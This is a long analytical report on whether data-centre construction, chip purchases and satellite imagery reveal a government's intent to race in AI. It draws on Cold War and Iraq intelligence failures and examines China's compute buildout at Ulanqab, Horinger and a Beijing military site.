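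Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when low. The experiments measured what people believed, so they do not show that a sender who incurs reducible costs is more honest.

Data centres fit Fearon's model less well in that they are useful. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, raised this problem for troop mobilisation. Mobilising costs money but also improves a country's chances in a war, and bluffing becomes possible again in a model that includes both effects. *Signaling or Safeguarding*, a doctoral dissertation, takes the argument further by treating mobilisation as an investment that hedges against the failure of deterrence. A government unsure whether to accelerate might build data centres for the same reason, since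 they would impress a rival, earn money from ordinary customers and keep the option open. Spending billions on them therefore does not show that the government has decided to accelerate.

A developer could try to signal restraint by leaving its land uncleared, but it gives up nothing by doing so if it had no chips to put there. Giving up a place in TSMC's queue, or paying to cancel a lease, would be harder to fake. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has looked for costly signals of this sort in AI policy. It suggests public commitments to test models as a way of tying hands and licensing requirements for algorithms as a way of sinking costs, neither of which would be visible in satellite images.

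An owner that wants to hide can also lower q and d. If it learns that analysts count cooling fans, it can cover the fans, or speed up development by taking chips from its customers. An analyst who estimates q and d from companies that build openly will therefore get values that are too high for an owner that has studied the analyst's methods.

### Where the model can mislead

Nobody has measured q, and the available estimates of d come mostly from sites that analysts already knew about. With F at 0.9 and the same prior, a search that finds nothing gives a posterior anywhere from 5 to 16 per cent as q varies from 0.5 to 0.9 and d from 0.5 to 0.95. Reporting "11 per cent" without that range overstates the method's precision.

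The prior matters even more. If two analysts both set q, d and F at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively and find no new building, one who started at 60 per cent should now be at 43 per cent, and one who started at 5 per cent should be at about 2.5 per cent. They still disagree about what to do, although both have updated correctly.

Real observers may not update in this way. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how American and British officials judged the intentions of the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents. She argues that intelligence organisations rely on weapons counts because they have spent years learning to collect them, while political leaders give more weight to vivid impressions such as face-to-face meetings. Leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to explain away even signs of restraint that require real sacrifice.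 In the model's terms, they use a likelihood ratio close to 1 for any reassuring evidence. If AI follows the same pattern, agencies will probably overrate chip counts as evidence of intent, and some of the leaders they brief will ignore a lack of new construction that should have lowered their estimate.

The model also treats a decision as either made or not made, when intentions keep changing. Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this "type shift" problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*, their paper on how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Standard signalling theory assumes that a state's character stays fixed, but officials leave office, and those who remain may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. A signal that would be convincing from an unchanging government can therefore fail. Patell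 and Guest add that a sum that looks large today may be trivial to a country that powerful AI has made much richer, so an expensive show of restraint could become less convincing as the technology improves.

For the same reason, the result of an empty search goes out of date. Suppose an empty search lowers the probability that a developer has decided to accelerate to 11 per cent, and a developer that has not yet decided to accelerate has a 2 per cent chance of doing so each month. If nobody searches again, the probability will be back at 20 per cent in a little over five months.

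## What construction and purchases revealed about earlier weapons programmes

Nobody has measured how often construction reveals a decision to develop AI faster. But governments have spent decades looking for each other's secret weapons programmes, and historians can now compare many of their conclusions with what was really happening. Observers made a different mistake in each of four well-documented cases. Germany failed to identify the American atomic bomb project. American analysts then expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, and a decade after that they predicted a large Soviet missile force that did not exist. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies took an Iraqi purchase of rocket parts as evidence of a nuclear programme.

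### The Manhattan Project

The United States decided in 1942 to build an atomic bomb, and the army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. The army built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, reactors at Hanford in Washington State and a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

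German intelligence never worked out what these sites were for. Some of the best evidence comes from secret recordings of ten German nuclear scientists whom Britain held at Farm Hall, an English country house, in 1945. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, at first refused to believe that the Americans had used an atomic bomb.

Germany could not photograph Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a spy at the gates would have seen another large plant in a country with many new munitions factories. The Manhattan Project employed only about one in 400 of America's civilian workers. German physicists had also concluded that nobody could build an atomic bomb before the war ended, so they had little reason to wonder what the Americans were building.

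In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. That April he wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working in secret. Their silence was strong evidence because they had been publishing eagerly and would probably have continued if nothing had changed. Soviet intelligence already had reports of British bomb research, and it later had informants inside Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The Soviet Union therefore learned of the project from journals and people, while Germany learned nothing from the construction.

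### The first Soviet bomb

Stalin ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union built its nuclear cities deep in the forest and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. With so little to observe, American analysts estimated when the bomb would be ready from Soviet industry, uranium supplies and the time their own country had needed. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces their estimates:

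| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Steury notes that further analysis had made the estimates more precise but less accurate. According to War on the Rocks, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and President Truman thought it would never succeed.

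A Soviet purchase gave the analysts an excellent clue. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, was making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into uranium metal. By mid-January the Soviets reportedly required 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to exceptional purity.

*Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes how Lowenhaupt and his colleagues tested other explanations for the calcium. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of less pure calcium for radio valves, and some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-nuclear uses. British investigators surveyed other industries in Britain and on the continent to make sure that the calcium was not a false lead. A laboratory in Iowa then analysed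 samples from Bitterfeld and found them pure enough for making reactor fuel.

A source inside the factory also supplied papers showing that three railway wagons of calcium had left for Elektrostal, near Moscow, on 26 July 1947. The Americans already knew that Elektrostal had received uranium ore and that German uranium specialists were working there. They had correctly identified what the Soviet Union was buying, where it was going and why.

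The analysts still got the date wrong. The calcium was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and in June 1947 they inferred that the Soviet Union was building two large reactors to make plutonium. But they believed it had only 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. At 60 tons a month, the Soviet Union would have used all of this in less than four years. The analysts concluded that the programme was going badly, but the size of the calcium order should have made them doubt their estimates of the ore supply.

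Those figures came from prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining other deposits in the Urals. In July 1948 the CIA told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that it had revised its estimates of Soviet uranium because of new information, but it kept mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. It had also heard that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority was "seriously disturbed by the ...". An informant's report like this may describe an official's mood accurately but still be a poor guide to when a project will finish.

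Soviet spying explains only part of the error. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, writes that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years before the date the Americans thought most probable. The Americans had also assumed that export controls were slowing the programme, and they based their timetable on America's progress even though the Soviet Union already knew a bomb would work.

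The explosion was much easier to detect than the preparations. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters. The monitoring system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes, but this time laboratory analysis confirmed a plutonium bomb. The CIA's estimators were so cut off from this work that on 20 September they again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

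### The missile gap

The next big error was an overestimate. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed to have organised mass production of ICBMs. American officials feared a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States.

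The missile had flown, but it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and concentrate on a smaller replacement. Nothing that the Americans could see at the time revealed that decision. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the projections that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the numbers established later:

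| Date | Actual ICBM launchers | Joint estimate | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint estimate's lower figures assumed that one factory was making missiles, and the higher ones assumed two. The agencies then estimated how many launchers such factories might supply, although they had not identified any operational site. A special CIA task force calculated, based partly on what American contractors had needed, that a force of 500 missiles would require numerous factories and up to 500,000 construction workers. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the known test range at Tyuratam.

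Analysts had a reasonable excuse for discounting this lack of evidence, because American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review written in 1968, records their conclusion that a lack of firm evidence did not mean no missiles had been deployed. They were right, but the failure to find workers, factories and launch sites should still have lowered their estimate.

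The Air Force instead concluded that the searchers were missing a large programme. In August 1960 it projected 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the CIA's director favoured 400 and the Army and Navy 200. They had much the same evidence, but disagreed mainly about whether the Soviet Union wanted military superiority, a strong deterrent or something more modest. Parkinson and Potter add that the agencies' many dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of individual services.

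Satellite photographs largely settled the argument over the missile gap. An American Corona satellite took the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, and analysts identified two ICBM complexes in images from June and July 1961. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had already told them that the gap was a hoax. That September, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25.

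The analysts reached this conclusion without seeing the whole country. They believed they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had found five confirmed or possible complexes. If there had been 20 complexes with eight launchers each (160 in total), and each complex had an even chance of lying in a covered area, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 2 per cent. A force of the projected size was therefore very unlikely, unless the Soviet Union had concentrated its launchers in the areas that the Americans could not see.

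The CIA and most other agencies also used the images to forecast the number of launchers, based on the sites under construction and the time needed to complete them. They predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force still expected about 250. The same estimate confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, close to what the agencies had already believed. The Soviet Union had carried out a big missile build-up, but most of those missiles were aimed at Europe and could not reach the United States.

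### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War even though international inspectors were visiting the country. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspections at the time focused on facilities that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Many American analysts later feared repeating the mistake.

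In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and officials intercepted a shipment in Jordan. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes had the same dimensions as the casings of an artillery rocket Iraq already made.

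In October 2002 most intelligence agencies nevertheless judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and counted the tubes as important evidence. The State Department's analysts rejected both claims. The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for rockets, but accepted on other grounds that the programme had restarted. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not resumed it. It concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

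Iraq did buy the tubes and try to hide the purchase. But United Nations sanctions prohibited it from importing them for any purpose, so it would have bought them secretly whether they were for rockets or centrifuges. The secrecy therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, as did the order itself once analysts knew that Iraq made rockets of the same size. At Bitterfeld, by contrast, investigators had looked hard for another use for the calcium and found none.

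### Capability and intention

An American military dictionary quoted in the CIA's *Notes in National Intelligence* defines an enemy's capabilities as the courses of action it is physically able to take, considering such factors as time, space and the strength of its forces. A factory that could make 200 missiles did not give the Soviet Union the capability to fire them in 1961, because firing them also required launch sites. Similarly, an AI developer cannot use chips without a powered building to put them in.

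Cynthia Grabo worked on warning in American intelligence for decades. In *Anticipating Surprise*, she rejected the old military rule that analysts should estimate what an enemy can do and leave aside what it intends to do. She argued that governments need a judgement about intentions, and that an extraordinary military build-up is often the best evidence of them, since states rarely pay for one without expecting to use it. Her argument is strongest for armies gathering at a border, which are expensive and earn no revenue, and weaker for data centres, which their owners may be building to serve customers.

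The missile gap shows how confusing it can be to change the basis of an estimate. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Senators suspected that the government had changed the method to make the threat look smaller. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, insisted that the new estimate also reflected better evidence, but even its lower figures were far too high.

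In that case and in Iraq, analysts filled gaps in their knowledge of a government's weapons with assumptions about its goals. Their mistake about the Soviet bomb was different. They knew Stalin wanted one but underestimated how quickly he could get it. An analyst who correctly concludes that a government has decided to accelerate AI development could make the same mistake by assuming it will build at the usual speed. Anyone who relied on the usual construction time for an American data centre, for example, would have overestimated how long xAI needed for its first site in Memphis.

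### How far the comparison holds for AI

Outsiders can observe AI hardware far more easily than earlier analysts could observe weapons plants. The first Corona satellite photographs could show only objects more than about 12 metres across. Even free satellite images are now slightly sharper, and commercial ones are far sharper. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* recounts how CIA analysts in 1958 had to work out the power supply to nuclear plants in the Urals from a Soviet magazine's photograph of a control room. Analysts studying an American data centre can often consult permits and company accounts as well as satellite images.

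The purpose of AI chips is harder to determine because they have a huge civilian market. The Soviet calcium order of 360 tons a year was at least 70 times what American firms made for all non-nuclear uses. An extra order of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a tiny fraction of the world's stock, and the buyer could have many ordinary uses for them. AI chips are more like Iraq's tubes than Bitterfeld's calcium, but they have many more plausible uses than the tubes did.

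A data centre's design also reveals less about its use than a missile site's did. Photographs of Soviet missile sites showed that the medium-range launchers could not fire ICBMs, so analysts could tell which targets they threatened, but a data centre's design does not show whether its owner is training a new model. Training also releases nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet bomb test. If the developer keeps the finished model secret, outsiders may have no comparable evidence to correct a mistaken estimate.

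Flerov's clue would also be weaker today, because AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. A company that published nothing for a year might only be protecting its products. Silence would be more informative if researchers at several universities and companies had published regularly and then all stopped at about the same time.

AI also leaves less time to correct a mistaken estimate. The date the Americans thought most likely for the first Soviet bomb was nearly four years too late. If the compute used to train leading models keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, it will double in about six months and increase more than 200-fold in nearly four years.

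These four cases cannot show how often such evidence misleads. Historians and official inquiries have studied them closely because most were serious failures, and few people write about routine estimates that proved right. The medium-range missile count, for example, was accurate but is much less famous than the missile gap.

Baker's review of nuclear agreements gives a more encouraging picture, because it covers whole inspection systems. The strongest systems have had no known major failures, and they detected the few serious violations that governments are known to have attempted. But these systems depend on governments declaring their facilities and admitting inspectors, which no government has agreed to do for AI data centres. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how much uranium or plutonium a plant holds and check that none has gone missing, whereas inspectors who counted every chip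 in a data centre would still need to find out what the chips were computing. Baker suggests building verification mechanisms into the chips themselves, though in 2023 he thought further research was needed to do this without exposing the owner's secrets.

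## China's data centres as evidence of its intentions

Archives and inspectors eventually showed what the Soviet Union and Iraq had been doing. Outsiders have nothing comparable for China's AI plans, and people who study the same data centres disagree about what the Chinese government wants. David Sacks's argument against an American pause depends on whether China has decided to race for the most capable AI. If it has not, American companies may be hurrying to beat a government that is trying to do something else.

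### Race, shortage or wide use

Some observers think China has not decided to race, and cite its modest spending as evidence. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the race to AGI a misleading narrative and argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic. The believer points out that in 2017 the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The sceptic replies that a commitment to AI is not the same as a race towards AGI, and that Beijing spent only $300 million on a much-publicised AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

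Others think China would buy far more compute if it could get the chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes this view and notes that executives at leading Chinese developers name a lack of compute as one of their main constraints. Anthropic competes with those developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in making this argument. The executives' complaints are still good evidence that at least some Chinese companies want to go faster than they can.

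Another possibility is that the government mainly wants people to use AI throughout the economy. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen presents his and co-author Meg Rithmire's argument that the spread of AI may matter more than having the most capable model. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that panellists broadly agreed the policy is meant to raise productivity in fields such as manufacturing and healthcare.

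Government documents leave it unclear whether China has decided to accelerate AI development. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the Five-Year Plan published in 2026 mentions AGI separately from general-purpose large models. But it also describes China's pursuit of AGI as led by scientists and companies, with no central project like the Manhattan Project. DeepSeek could therefore have decided to accelerate while the government was mostly trying to get factories to use existing models.

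### Spending and capacity

China had about 24 GW of working data-centre capacity in October 2026, compared with 56 GW in the United States, according to SemiAnalysis figures from the Financial Times. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*, which relayed the figures, adds that Chinese developers were building or had announced another 50 GW. Much of the two countries' working capacity must run ordinary computing rather than AI. Epoch AI's catalogue has 15.1 GW of IT power and covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, which suggests a world total for AI of very roughly 33 GW, far less than the 80 GW in these two countries.

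Forecasts of China's data-centre growth are less dramatic than the announcements. The research firm BloombergNEF expects the country's working capacity to more than double in five years, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). Doubling in that time requires growth of only about 15 per cent a year.

The Chinese government's largest known spending plan may predate the news reports about it. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, published on 9 June 2026, reported that officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile would run most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. The discussions were at an early stage. The next day, Trivium China's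 *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that officials had given the same total in January 2025, when they published guidelines for national data infrastructure. If both reports describe one plan, an analyst who took Bloomberg's story as evidence of a new decision would have dated that decision almost a year and a half too late, although the target for domestic technology may still have been new.

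The plan comes to about $59 billion a year and excludes private companies. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China's main private developers would spend another $102 billion in 2026, against $764 billion for five American companies. Together, the state plan and the private spending come to about a fifth of the American total. But Heffernan also cites estimates that spending is growing by over 80 per cent a year at the Chinese companies and about 76 per cent at the American ones. China's lower spending therefore does not rule out that someone in China has decided to accelerate.

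Comparisons in dollars can mislead in both directions. Construction is cheaper in China, where a 400 MW building would cost about $2.4 billion, compared with $4 billion in America, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. But the hardware costs much more than the building. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts xAI's site at $35.8 billion and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each. On these estimates, a dollar spent at Horinger bought about 40 per cent as much compute as a dollar spent at xAI's site.

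### A campus built in about 15 months

Ulanqab has 89 data centres in operation or planned, and companies have committed to about 15 GW of capacity there, Világgazdaság reports. As many as 30,000 workers have come from across the country to build them, according to CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom*.

The largest building belongs to Envision, a Chinese wind-turbine manufacturer. Al Jazeera compared satellite images of Envision's Galaxy Campus, and Lebanon24 summarises the results. The site was farmland with a small village in July 2025, and about 15 months later it had a 120,000-square-metre computing building. Envision (2026) announced on 6 August that the campus was in operation, but according to Al Jazeera the company delivered the first phase to customers only in late October.

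The highest published figure for the campus's power is almost 17 times the lowest. SemiAnalysis visited the campus in September, and Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* reports what SemiAnalysis found. The table converts each figure into compute, assuming that all the power goes to servers like those at Horinger.

| Published figure | What it describes | H100-equivalents it could support |
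|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | First phase, according to SemiAnalysis | 57,000 |
| About 200 MW | First phase, according to Al Jazeera | 95,000 |
| 800 MW | IT capacity planned for the end of 2027 | 380,000 |
| More than 2 GW | Envision's plan for the whole campus | 950,000 |

Edison warns in *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America's Stargate* that some of these figures may include cooling or cover different stages of the project. Envision also advertises room for a million AI chips, but this is the design capacity of the finished building. Huawei was on course to ship about 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, so the building could hold more than a year's output at that rate.

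The photographs are better evidence of when Envision decided to build than of what anyone will do there. If securing the land and approvals took three to twelve months, Envision probably chose the site between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. Two internet companies will use the campus, but SemiAnalysis did not name them.

### What the Horinger site contains

Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. By August 2026 three AI buildings were working, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The account of the same analysis in Xataka gives 286 MW, but this is the capacity of four buildings, including one that Epoch AI does not expect to open until December. Epoch AI also assumes that servers fill only about 76 per cent of the racks, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Applying that rate reconciles the two figures:

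286 MW × 0.76 = 217 MW

Epoch AI expects 216 MW of IT power once the fourth building opens. The figures of 286 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents are not directly comparable, because the first is the full capacity of four buildings and the second counts the chips in three partly filled ones.

Epoch AI estimated the site's power at 286 MW from its cooling equipment, as it does elsewhere. It checked this against the capacity of the substation, 304 MW, and the backup generators, 230 MW, both within about 20 per cent of the estimate. These checks make the power estimate more credible but do not show how many racks are full. Epoch AI used Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation, to estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. If all the racks were full of the same chips, the three buildings would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

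Horinger has 18 per cent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 per cent of its compute. The difference comes mostly from the chips. SemiAnalysis considers Nvidia's latest chips about 2.5 times as efficient, according to Xataka. ChinaTalk's comparison of two server systems gives a similar result. Huawei's system performs nearly twice as many operations as Nvidia's but uses about four times as much power.

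The next building may have much less compute per megawatt than the existing ones. Epoch AI expects it to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW in early 2028. At Google's Omaha site, by contrast, Epoch AI expects each new building to have far more compute than the last on the same power. However, H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic performance, so they may undervalue a chip that is better suited to serving users.

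Official totals need similar care. Local authorities report about 146,000 petaflops of AI computing (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second) in the whole Horinger district, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 160,000 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic for Huawei's campus alone. Both figures can be right if the authorities counted 16-bit arithmetic, which typically runs at half the speed, or if their total predates Huawei's newest building.

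### Why buildings can outnumber the chips to fill them

Chinese officials have reasons to build data centres that have little to do with advanced AI. Inner Mongolia generates more electricity than it can easily use, and Ma (2026) argues that the government wants computing to absorb surplus renewable power. Poorer provinces also hope for jobs and new industries. Guizhou, in the south-west, has attracted dozens of data centres but carries one of the country's heaviest debt burdens, and researchers have found little benefit to local incomes, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills*. A province with cheap power and land might therefore approve the same buildings whether or not Beijing had decided to accelerate AI development.

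Chips are much harder to get. American export controls keep the best ones out of China, and Huawei cannot obtain enough high-bandwidth memory to make replacements for them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory in usable form as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028.

By a rough calculation, the plans far exceed the supply of chips. At Horinger's ratio, Ulanqab's 15 GW of commitments could run about 7 million H100-equivalents if all of it went to AI servers. Huawei's expected output for 2025 included 653,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with about 76 per cent of an H100's capacity, or roughly half a million H100-equivalents. Filling Ulanqab at that rate would take about 14 years. Output should grow, and other companies make chips too, but much of Ulanqab's capacity could stand empty for years or go to ordinary computing.

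In October 2024, *Tech war* (Pan, 2024) reported that local governments, state telecoms companies and private investors had built or started more than 250 data centres, and that experts feared an oversupply. Since then, Világgazdaság has reported that the price of renting AI chips in China is rising, which would be surprising if many of them were idle. Empty racks in 2026 are therefore more likely to result from a shortage of chips than a shortage of customers.

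A tender for chips is no more reliable as evidence than an empty building. In July 2025 Bloomberg found plans to install about 115,000 Nvidia chips, all banned from export to China, in data centres in and around the western region of Xinjiang. American officials believed only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached the whole country, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with the black market doubted that any smuggling network could deliver more than 100,000.

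### Why purchases can understate demand

Chinese companies cannot legally buy all the chips they want, so their purchases are a poor measure of their demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates their legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. About half of that came from nearly 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with the export rules. The H20 is poor at training but may be better than the H100 at serving users. These purchases are not good evidence that China cares more about using AI than developing it, because American rules had removed the better training chips from the market.

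Smuggling adds an unknown amount of compute. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of compute, that sum would buy nearly 80,000 H100-equivalents. If the allegation is right, the official estimate of 25,000 chips was probably much too low.

Companies can also rent chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their leading models on American chips in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, American law restricted sales of the chips to China but not remote access from China. The rented chips don't appear in China's imports or in satellite images of Inner Mongolia, so both sources miss some of the compute that matters most for training.

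Analysts also cannot infer how many chips China has from the quality of its models. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is around six and a half months, Heffernan reports. The institute attributes the difference to Chinese developers training their models on the outputs of American ones. Someone who knew only that the lead was short might wrongly infer that China had a large hidden stock of chips.

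The shortage is partly China's own choice. Washington has agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to Chinese customers, and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock at the end of 2025, more compute than Huawei was due to produce that year. By June 2026 none had been shipped, which Bloomberg read as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in Chinese chips. If Beijing caused the delay, the delay is some of the better evidence against an all-out race, because a government in a great hurry would probably have taken the chips. But a government preparing for a longer race might refuse them to guarantee its own manufacturers a market.

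### The military complex near Beijing

China might also be hiding part of its effort. The Financial Times reported that China was building a high-security military complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing, ten times the size of the Pentagon, with signs of underground construction. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, discusses the complex in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He accepts that it is probably a command centre but suggests that it could also conceal a huge data centre, with a nearby lake to cool the chips and mask some of their heat.

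Reports describe a large, secret military site with underground works. The data centre is conjecture, and Webster acknowledges that his preliminary review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. He adds that a covert programme would try to hide such evidence, which may be true, but finding none still cannot make his theory more likely.

The size of the complex is weak evidence too. A data centre for 10,000 chips needs only about half an acre of floor space, so a much smaller base could hide one. Webster argues that a covert programme would prefer a single huge campus because distance slows data transfer between chips. But a Chinese developer has reportedly trained one model across several data centres using different kinds of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model*. Ordinary commercial buildings might hide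 a programme better than a complex that foreign newspapers are already watching.

Analysts could still test the idea. With Huawei chips like those at Horinger, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 MW of IT power, so they could look for new power lines and a substation of roughly that capacity. The heat would be hard to hide in a lake, because 210 MW could warm more than 4 million cubic metres of water by 1°C in a day if none of the heat escaped. Thermal images taken on winter nights could show whether the lake was unusually warm compared with others nearby.

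Chip records would offer a separate check. Diverting 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about a fifth of the 910Cs that Huawei was due to make in 2025, and its commercial customers would probably notice. Smuggled Nvidia chips would be harder to detect from Huawei's deliveries and would need less power. A search that found nothing could therefore make a very large data centre at the complex unlikely, but it would not rule out a small one.

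### What would tell the explanations apart

As long as chips are scarce, China's total purchases would be much the same whether or not its government wanted to race. How China divides its chips is better evidence of its intentions. A government racing towards AGI would have good reason to pool them under one or two developers, while one that wanted AI to be widely used would spread them among cloud services, state companies and provinces.

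DeepSeek's share of Huawei's chips so far does not suggest pooling. In a leaked transcript, its founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips (Tech Buzz China, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*). That is 2 per cent of the Ascend chips Huawei was due to ship in 2025. DeepSeek may have other chips, and its share could grow, since it reportedly plans a 1 GW site in Ulanqab (Global Times, *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan*, 2026).

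Z.ai, another Chinese developer, has finished a 1 GW data centre for training its own models on Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to a single unnamed source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. At Horinger's ratio, a full gigawatt would run about 480,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as all the 910Cs due in 2025. If Z.ai filled the site while its competitors waited for chips, that would be strong evidence that someone had decided to give it priority. Several developers filling sites of this size at once would more likely mean that China had more chips than outsiders thought.

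State orders that displaced commercial buyers would show that the government was involved. Alibaba and Tencent, as listed companies, might have to explain the late deliveries to investors. An analyst would then need to know who received the chips. Renting them to hospitals and factories through China Mobile would fit a policy of wide use, while sending them to a single training cluster would make a race much more plausible. Fortune's *China warns against disorderly competition* (2025) reports that Beijing's planners have warned against "disorderly competition" in AI and promised better national planning. They could use such planning either to prevent waste or to concentrate resources.

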